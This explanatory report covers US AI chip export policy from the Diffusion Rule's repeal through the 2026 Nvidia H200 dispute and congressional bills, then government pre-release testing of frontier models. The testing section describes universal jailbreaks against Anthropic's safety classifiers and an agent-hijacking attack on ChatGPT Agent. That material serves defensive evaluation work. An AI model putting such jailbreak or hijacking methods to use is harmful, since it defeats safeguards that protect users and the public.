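Anthropic supported the rule more strongly than any other large AI developer. In its comment of 29 April, it asked the Trump administration to keep the rule, start it on time and lower the size limit for exempt small orders. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and more chips for countries in the rule's middle group that signed agreements with Washington. Under its proposal, countries at high risk of smuggling would have had to sign such agreements before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The terms would have included aligning their export controls with those of the US, acting against smuggling and remote access from China, and stopping their companies from working with the Chinese military.

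Anthropic argued on national security grounds, but it also stood to gain. It said in its comment that American AI developers were short of chips, and that global supply could not meet the needs of both the American and overseas data centres then planned. If so, a cap on Polish or Indian purchases would have left more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic and its cloud suppliers. Anthropic presented the cap as a way to stop AI data centres from moving abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. BIS had put more weight on diversion, and accepted in the rule's text that American developers might need large clusters overseas.

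Nvidia responded on the day of the announcement. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, wrote that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and that the rule would do nothing for American security. He also complained that it covered technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. The fastest gaming cards did exceed the TPP limit, but the effect on gamers would have been small because BIS had extended an existing exemption so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could be exported without a licence to almost any country outside the embargoed group.

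The chip industry's trade bodies objected before they had seen the final text. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and SEMI wrote to Biden to complain. After the rule was published, the SIA said the government had rushed out a major change days before a presidential transition, without meaningful advice from the industry.

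Cloud companies took different positions on the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and predicted that it would push other countries to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a narrower case in February, asking the Trump administration to remove the numerical limits on the middle group but keep the security standards for data centres, which a company of Microsoft's size could meet more easily than most. Google asked the government to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to Just Security.

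OpenAI wanted to revise the rule rather than scrap it. Its March proposals to the White House recommended "making updates to the AI diffusion rule" as part of a strategy to promote American AI abroad. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* explains that OpenAI would have kept different levels of access for different countries, with changes to encourage democratic uses of AI and protect American infrastructure. Chris Lehane, who signed the proposals, wrote that export controls should ensure America was "winning diffusion", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. OpenAI sells access to models, so it stood to benefit from both a lead over Chinese developers and foreign markets open to American AI.

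Industry disagreed less about enforcement. Google and the US Chamber of Commerce both wanted lighter rules than Anthropic did, but all three asked for more resources for BIS.

### Had earlier controls slowed China?

Anthropic assumed in its argument that the existing controls worked. It cited estimates by Epoch AI that since late 2021 American developers had increased the computing power used in training about fivefold a year, and Chinese developers only threefold. Over three years, those rates amount to 125-fold and 27-fold growth. However, the Chinese slowdown in these figures began almost a year before the October 2022 rule, so the controls cannot have started it, though they may have prolonged it. Epoch also called at least one of its estimates for a Chinese model speculative.

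DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave more direct testimony when he named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint. He said Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to match American results, and perhaps four times as much after accounting for their less efficient use of data. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, although a founder may exaggerate his handicaps to make his results look better.

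### Whether delay invited stockpiling

Anthropic claimed that Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of 15 May and that a pause would encourage more of it. This is plausible because, until the deadline, a shell company in a middle-group country such as Mexico could buy any number of chips without a licence if it hid its Chinese ownership. BIS had partly anticipated a rush by counting shipments towards each country's cap from January, but a cap on Mexico would not deter a buyer who planned to move the chips to China.

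However, the evidence Anthropic cited was a 46 per cent rise in Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 and $16 billion of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 before the April 2025 licence requirement. The Diffusion Rule applied to neither. The H20 orders also have another explanation. According to the headline of a Reuters story that Anthropic itself cited, they jumped because Chinese companies were adopting DeepSeek's models. These examples support the general point that Chinese buyers hurry when they expect a restriction, as they did in October 2023, but they are not evidence of a rush through third countries in early 2025.

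### Whether caps would push countries towards China

Brookings argued that limits on the middle group of countries would lower demand for American chips and encourage those countries to build computing systems without them. Oracle and Microsoft made much the same argument. Those countries could have switched quickly only if China had enough good chips left over to export.

China had few AI chips to export in early 2025. Anthropic said in its comment that Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, ran at 780 trillion operations per second, less than a third of the speed of Nvidia's GB200, and had half its performance per watt. It also cited a finding that only about 20 per cent of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects. Chinese developers were ordering over a million Nvidia chips. A middle-group government that reached its cap in 2026 would more likely have rented from an American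 cloud company than bought from Huawei.

The longer-term risk is harder to dismiss, because data centres last for years and software written for one maker's chips is expensive to move to another's. The caps also gave 150 governments reason to think Washington might ration their supply, and a government with that worry might reasonably support a second supplier, even a worse one. BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody can measure how many would have done so. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) records a backlash from allies and partners, so there was diplomatic harm even without a large shift to Chinese chips.

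### How much smuggling there was

In its comment, Anthropic described smugglers who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump and packed Nvidia chips alongside live lobsters. In response, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters.

Nvidia had a point about the bump. Anthropic's footnote shows that the woman was carrying Intel's Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary computer chips. Another of Anthropic's examples is just as weak: an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. Those chips were worth about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price Anthropic gives for an H100, so they were almost certainly not advanced AI chips.

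Nvidia's reply did not address the larger cases, which matter more. Prosecutors in Singapore were pursuing a fraud case over $390 million of servers, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek. At Anthropic's price per chip, that sum would buy at most about 16,600 H100s, and fewer after paying for the rest of each server. The allegations were still unproven in spring 2025. Anthropic also cited reporting by The Information that several smuggling groups regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million. Shipments that large travel as commercial freight with false paperwork, so it matters little that servers are too big to hide under clothing.

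Large-scale smuggling probably happened, though Anthropic's examples cannot show how much there was. They are better evidence for checks on buyers and more inspectors than for a cap on every middle-group country, because the people in these cases were already hiding where the goods would go.

### The repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) states that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the Biden policy ill-conceived and counterproductive. He promised to share American AI with trusted countries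 and keep it from adversaries.

These were largely the industry's arguments. Commerce did not dispute that Chinese companies were getting chips through third countries. It responded with three guidance documents, which cost companies less than a licence requirement but give officials less information. Commerce advised companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion, and warned them about the consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models and the risks of using Chinese AI chips, specifically some of Huawei's Ascend models. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as more checking for companies and more scope for cooperation with countries that the rule would have limited.

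The repeal also allowed much larger sales. Under the rule, a Gulf state would have had the same 50,000-chip cap as the rest of the middle group, unless approved operators built its data centres or its government gave assurances. CNAS links the repeal to the big AI deals that Trump announced with Gulf states, and to a wider shift from restricting American AI technology to promoting it abroad.

The worldwide chip licence, the national caps and the limits on where American cloud companies could build all lapsed in practice before anyone had to comply with them. The restriction on renting out training capacity lapsed in the same way, and Chinese companies kept renting American chips in overseas data centres. The older controls stayed in force, including the licence requirement for China and for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

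The control on model weights lapsed with the rest of the rule, although neither of Commerce's stated reasons for the repeal was specifically about it. None of the main industry objections had been about weights either. Commerce could have kept the weights control (entry 4E091) and dropped the caps, and Anthropic had asked in its comment for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". After the repeal, a developer could again store its most capable closed model in a middle-group country without meeting the rule's security requirements.

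The announcement only began the legal process of rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that Kessler had told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and that a formal notice and a replacement were still to come. BIS did not say when it would issue the replacement or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Until BIS published the formal notice, companies were relying on Kessler's instruction, which he or a successor could have withdrawn more easily than a new regulation.

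## The dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China, April 2025 to December 2026

A month before it repealed the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration tightened the older controls on China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, which the company had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. By January 2026 the administration had reversed that decision, asked for a share of the proceeds, and created a way for Nvidia to sell China a chip nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

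### The H20 licence and the revenue share

The government notified Nvidia directly, without first publishing a rule. The licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two, according to the company filing that TipRanks quotes. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had avoided earlier rules by lowering a quantity they measured while keeping the rest of the chip fast. The new requirement covered the two features it had kept fast in the H20. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

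The $5.5 billion was Nvidia's estimate of what it would lose on H20s it had already built or ordered parts for, since the chip had few buyers outside China. The company reused some of the materials, and the charge came to $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Chinese demand for the H20 was therefore about $7.1 billion that quarter, compared with total company revenue of $44.1 billion.

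In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets and said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales, and said he had asked for 20 per cent.

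The payment to the US Treasury, 15 per cent of each chip's price, had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The payment also did nothing to reduce the risk officials had cited in April, that the chips would help the Chinese army.

At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. The authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, so there was little revenue to share. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, less than 1% of the demand six months earlier.

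### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that American companies were then buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the formal terms and took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. The table compares those limits with the chips' published specifications, in rounded figures.

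| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| *Limit for case-by-case review* | *21,000* | *6,500* |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell), per chip | 40,000 | 8,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently set the limits just high enough to admit AMD's chip. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is similar to Nvidia's argument.

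Several of the conditions protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order for use in the United States or divert chip factories' capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. This cap is calculated separately for each product, so it stops rising once American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

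An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment on US soil, which helps the government collect revenue. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and Nvidia could otherwise ship it straight to China, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from abroad. Sellers therefore have to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government can tax them as imports. Morgan Lewis notes that Washington raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, describes the result as a 25 per cent cut for the government. An import tariff avoids the constitutional bar on export taxes, which had raised legal doubts about the H20 arrangement.

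Under the terms, a Chinese company could apply to install H200s in Shanghai and get a case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips.

### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang's strongest argument against the controls is that they help Huawei. A chipmaker improves by selling to demanding customers, fixing what they complain about and spending the revenue on its next design. A ban on Nvidia's sales sends Chinese internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which are demanding and have large budgets, to Huawei. Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and he called the controls a failure. By October he put the share at zero.

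He also argues that selling chips to China would keep its developers on Nvidia's software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and those programs need rework before they run on Huawei's chips. Huang says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If those researchers keep working in CUDA, their models run best on American chips, and a data centre in Brazil that wants to run a free Chinese model has a reason to buy from Nvidia. If they move to Huawei's software, it has a reason to buy from Huawei instead. On this view, the United States would then lose the market in the rest of the world even if its fastest chips stayed ahead of China's. Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that America does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

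In 2025 Huang estimated that China would soon be a $50 billion market for AI chips. Nvidia has to pay to develop each new generation of chips before it sells any, so losing a market of that size leaves it less money for research. The loss does more harm if a rival collects the revenue. On the military risk, Huang has said that the Chinese army would not build its systems on foreign chips that Washington could cut off at any time.

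### Amodei's case for withholding chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks chips are the only thing Chinese developers are short of. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published on 14 May 2026, gives the full argument.

Anthropic argues that a lack of computing power is the only constraint holding back China's AI developers, and that selling them chips now would remove it. It grants that China has excellent researchers, cheap and abundant energy, and plenty of data. Developers need computing power both to train models and to run them for customers. Anthropic thinks better algorithms cannot make up for the shortage for long, because researchers find them by running experiments, which also take computing power. As AI models take over more of that research, Anthropic expects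 whoever has more chips to improve faster, turning an advantage in hardware into a lasting one in AI.

The paper describes two versions of 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects transformative AI. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Democracies then have some leverage in talks with Beijing about safety, and time to fix weaknesses in their software before Chinese hackers have a comparable model. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, helped by looser chip sales, chips rented abroad and copying from American models. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

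The second scenario also counters Huang's point about world markets. Huawei has few chips to spare because Chinese customers want them all. If those customers could buy from Nvidia, Huawei could sell its older chips abroad, and Chinese data centres would spread through poorer countries. American sales to China would then help build the foreign competition that Huang warns about.

Anthropic would gain from the policy it recommends, as it would have from the Diffusion Rule. It opposes Nvidia in this dispute but also uses Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

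*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of asserting beliefs and refusing to consider evidence against them. Anthropic's paper gives some grounds for this. It calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to loopholes and copying. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, since Anthropic could cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls worked and a narrow one as evidence that they needed tightening. Anthropic also discounts Chinese officials who call the controls futile, on the grounds that they are trying to influence Washington, but accepts what Chinese executives say about their shortage of chips, even though executives who want to buy American chips have a motive too. The paper says the lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" without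 showing how Anthropic arrived at it.

### Whether Huawei lacks customers or factories

The claim that export bans strengthen Chinese rivals depends on what limits Huawei's growth. If Huawei could make more chips but has too few customers, closing the market to Nvidia helps it grow. If it already sells every chip it can make, losing some customers to Nvidia would hardly change its output, and each imported H200 would add to China's total computing power.

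Most of the evidence suggests that factories limit China's chip production. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese factories have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, and cannot yet make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. American and allied controls on equipment cause much of this, and selling H200s would not relax them. Anthropic also quotes a manager at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

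Those percentages are based on plans, not counts of finished chips, and they leave out other Chinese chipmakers. The ratio would fall from 4 to 2 per cent if Huawei's output stayed level while Nvidia's doubled, so the fall doesn't mean that Huawei is shrinking. Nvidia also supplies the whole world, so Huawei could matter a great deal in China with a small fraction of Nvidia's volume.

Huawei's chips have also had quality problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on them, but went back to Nvidia's chips for training after persistent technical failures and used Huawei's only to run the model. This fits Huang's account in one respect, because running models for customers is easier than training them and gives a weaker chipmaker a way to learn.

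Anthropic also replies that Beijing began its big chip subsidy programmes years before the first American controls. This shows that China wanted its own chip industry in any case, but the controls may still have helped it grow, because a subsidised chipmaker needs buyers and few Chinese companies chose Huawei while they could get Nvidia's best chips. Huang is probably right that the controls gave Huawei a home market sooner than it would otherwise have won one. But Huawei could not make enough chips to meet the demand, so Chinese developers were short of chips in the meantime.

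The importance of each effect depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. Chips sold in 2026 would still be running in 2028, Anthropic's date for those systems. If Anthropic is right, a chip shortage in China now matters more than a stronger Huawei in 2035. If powerful AI takes another fifteen years, China has time to build the factories it lacks, and the case for keeping its developers on American products is stronger.

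### What Beijing allowed and what Nvidia sold

Chinese officials also sought to limit purchases of American chips, though both men wrote as if Washington decided how many China used. In January 2026 the officials signalled that companies should buy the H200 only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). On the day BIS announced the new terms, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip.

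Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips by May, but sales started slowly. On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him describing a "very small quantity".

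That testimony was soon out of date. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China between late July and late October, and then stopped, as Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reported. Colette Kress, who was running the company at the time, gave no reason. Nvidia has not said how many chips this was. At the $23,500 or so that Anthropic gave in 2025 as the price of an H100,

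$2.4 billion ÷ $23,500 ≈ 102,000 chips.

The true number is probably lower, because an H200 costs more. But 80,000 H200s would still exceed the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as Poland over three years. A large developer could train a very capable model on them, so the sales were not trivial by the time they ended.

Beijing's reluctance to buy the chips is awkward for both sides. Huang's argument depends on Chinese developers staying on American technology if Washington lets them, but the Chinese government showed that it could move them off it anyway. It had good reason to, because Washington had made American supply unreliable by banning the H20, allowing it again and then threatening other products. The reluctance is also awkward for supporters of export controls, because a government that believed computing power was its main shortage might have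 been expected to take every H200 on offer. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies wanted the chips and officials were protecting Huawei's future orders. If so, the officials agreed with Huang that imports would hurt Huawei, and accepted slower progress in AI to prevent that.

The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research has held up worst. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103 per cent on a year earlier. Hopper sales to China made up 2 per cent of that. Net income more than doubled to $65.3 billion, and the company forecast further growth without any data-centre chip sales to China. The $50 billion a year that Huang hoped for would be about a ninth of Nvidia's annual revenue at that quarter's rate. Nvidia can fund its research without Chinese sales, at least while demand elsewhere holds up.

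### American buyers first

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises military spending.

The bill divided Nvidia from its biggest customers. Microsoft endorsed it publicly, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had told Senate staff it supported the bill. Anthropic also supported it. Cloud companies were waiting for chips that Nvidia could not make fast enough, and the bill would have given them priority over Alibaba and Tencent. They could also present their support as patriotic. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else, and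 that the bill was meant to solve a problem that did not exist.

If Nvidia was right, the bill would have cost it almost nothing, because it could have certified every sale. But American buyers had orders outstanding for most of the period, and while that lasted, a strict duty to serve them first would have worked as a ban, which gave Nvidia good reason to fight the bill so hard. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort with White House support and that Congress dropped the measure from the final defence law in December 2025.

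A month later, BIS wrote much of the same idea into its H200 terms through the certificates on American supply and the 50 per cent cap. BIS can drop those conditions at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the bill had it become law.

Huang has since moved closer to the bill's purpose. In his December 2026 testimony, he said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. At the hearing, Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the United States a year earlier, and claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Huang answered that he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details.

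### Location checks

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that are exported legally and then diverted elsewhere. Its House sponsors are Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose inspections of the buyer's data centre, signed statements from the company, or a system in which the chip responds to network signals.

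The signal method rests on simple physics. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is at most

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away.

A chip sold to a data centre in Singapore but moved to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not respond to a server in Singapore as quickly as a chip still there, so a fast response is good evidence that the chip hasn't moved. A slow response is weaker evidence that it has, because network congestion also delays signals. An unplugged chip doesn't respond at all, and an inspector would have to find out why.

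The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, though Nvidia's products support his account. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips across data centres, and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

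Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, found the signal method the cheapest option, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review described it as the hardest to evade. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to resist, which it mentioned less often. Chinese regulators had cited American tracking proposals when they summoned the company in July 2025, and a chip that sends its location to the US government is harder to sell in China. Nvidia played down the need for tracking as well. In October 2026 it called known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already had, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Huawei's small output.

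The bill also has weaknesses. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it provides for "periodic" inspections, when only unannounced ones would catch a careful smuggler. Commerce could also settle for signed statements, which a dishonest buyer would be willing to sign. And a mechanism that locates a chip cannot switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check for a valid operating licence before connecting.

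### The bills in December 2026

Nvidia lost most of its political protection in November 2026. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for alleged chip smuggling. He returned 11 days later. On 30 November the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It also signalled that it was open to limits on chip exports to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

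Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing on 3 December by saying, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Shortly before the hearing, Scott had given the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include three bills in the new defence act.

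The first bill is the Chip Security Act, and the second is the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks now sponsors with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren in place of the GAIN AI Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a say when an administration wants to loosen the rules. The third, the Match Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law as of 4 December, though Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. The GAIN AI Act has not returned as a separate bill.

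The administration has not taken a single position on the bills. White House officials wrote provisions on overseas data centres into the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Ten days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports were necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Trump has repeatedly said China should not have Blackwell chips, so the 18-month ban would mostly write his stated policy into law. It would not by itself stop H200 sales, which BIS could keep licensing if Nvidia and Beijing both wanted them.

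## Government testing, military contracts and restricted release, 2024 to May 2026

From 2024 to the spring of 2026, no federal rule required American developers to let officials test frontier models before release, but several companies allowed it voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements, working with its counterpart in London. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the memoranda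 were not legally binding.

### How a testing agreement works

A tester with an ordinary account can learn whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not much about what it could do if it complied. Developers therefore often provide CAISI with versions that have weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In posts published on the same day in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described what else they had handed over. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for such misuse. OpenAI also switched off its account-banning system so that the British testers could keep attacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*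 (2025) lists design documents, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that try to catch dangerous requests and answers.

Some tests measure a model's abilities, such as how much it could help someone hack a network or make a chemical or biological weapon. Others measure whether an attacker could get past the safeguards on those abilities. Testers of safeguards look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

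When government testers find a weakness, the developer tries to fix it and the testers attack again. The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI worked this way from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week, and the British team sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. After government testers found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's filters, the company redesigned the system instead of blocking that one attack. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

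CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found those flaws by attacking the released version. Testing before release can therefore miss serious problems, which is a reason to keep testing afterwards. Test results can also make the danger to the public look greater than it is, because an ordinary attacker cannot see a monitor's reasoning and would probably lose their account before finishing the attack.

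If a result is bad, CAISI can warn the developer and inform other agencies, but it has no power to delay the release, and the developer decides what to do.

Outsiders see only part of this work. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* shows that the American and British institutes released an overview and a technical report on o1 in December 2024. For the security improvements of 2025, NIST instead referred readers to the two companies' own posts. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It is sensible to keep a working jailbreak secret, but secrecy also means the public rarely learns what CAISI advised before a launch or whether the company followed the advice.

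On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new terms allow testing in classified facilities and let experts from other agencies take part. NIST also lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits, so officials wanted the tests partly to compare American and foreign models.

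### Why companies signed

Government testers know things that developers cannot easily find out, such as classified details of nuclear weapon design. Without security clearances, a company has trouble telling a dangerous answer from one found in a textbook. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, on a classifier for nuclear questions and has since applied it to Claude's traffic, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

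A government test also reassures customers. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, Schwartz thought OpenAI would not want a competitor to get official approval first. He also warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could defeat the institute's purpose. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI has since argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national regime. Like OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal, such a regime would favour established developers.

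CAISI could also become too accommodating without any lobbying, because it depends on developers for access and might lose it by testing harshly. Companies can withdraw access quickly, as the UK institute found in September 2026 when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the British testers therefore missed the period when the company could still change its safeguards before launch. The effect on testing was the same as if Anthropic had been punishing the institute, though nothing suggests that it was.

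The record supports the companies' claim that testing improves safeguards, but the companies wrote most of it. No one has reported a test result leading a developer to abandon a release, so it is unclear how the arrangement would work if fixes to a model were not enough.

Meanwhile, the government was becoming a customer. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials who bought models had different priorities from those who tested them and wanted fewer restrictions on use.

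### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a version named Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is also the fullest account of the negotiations.

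In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

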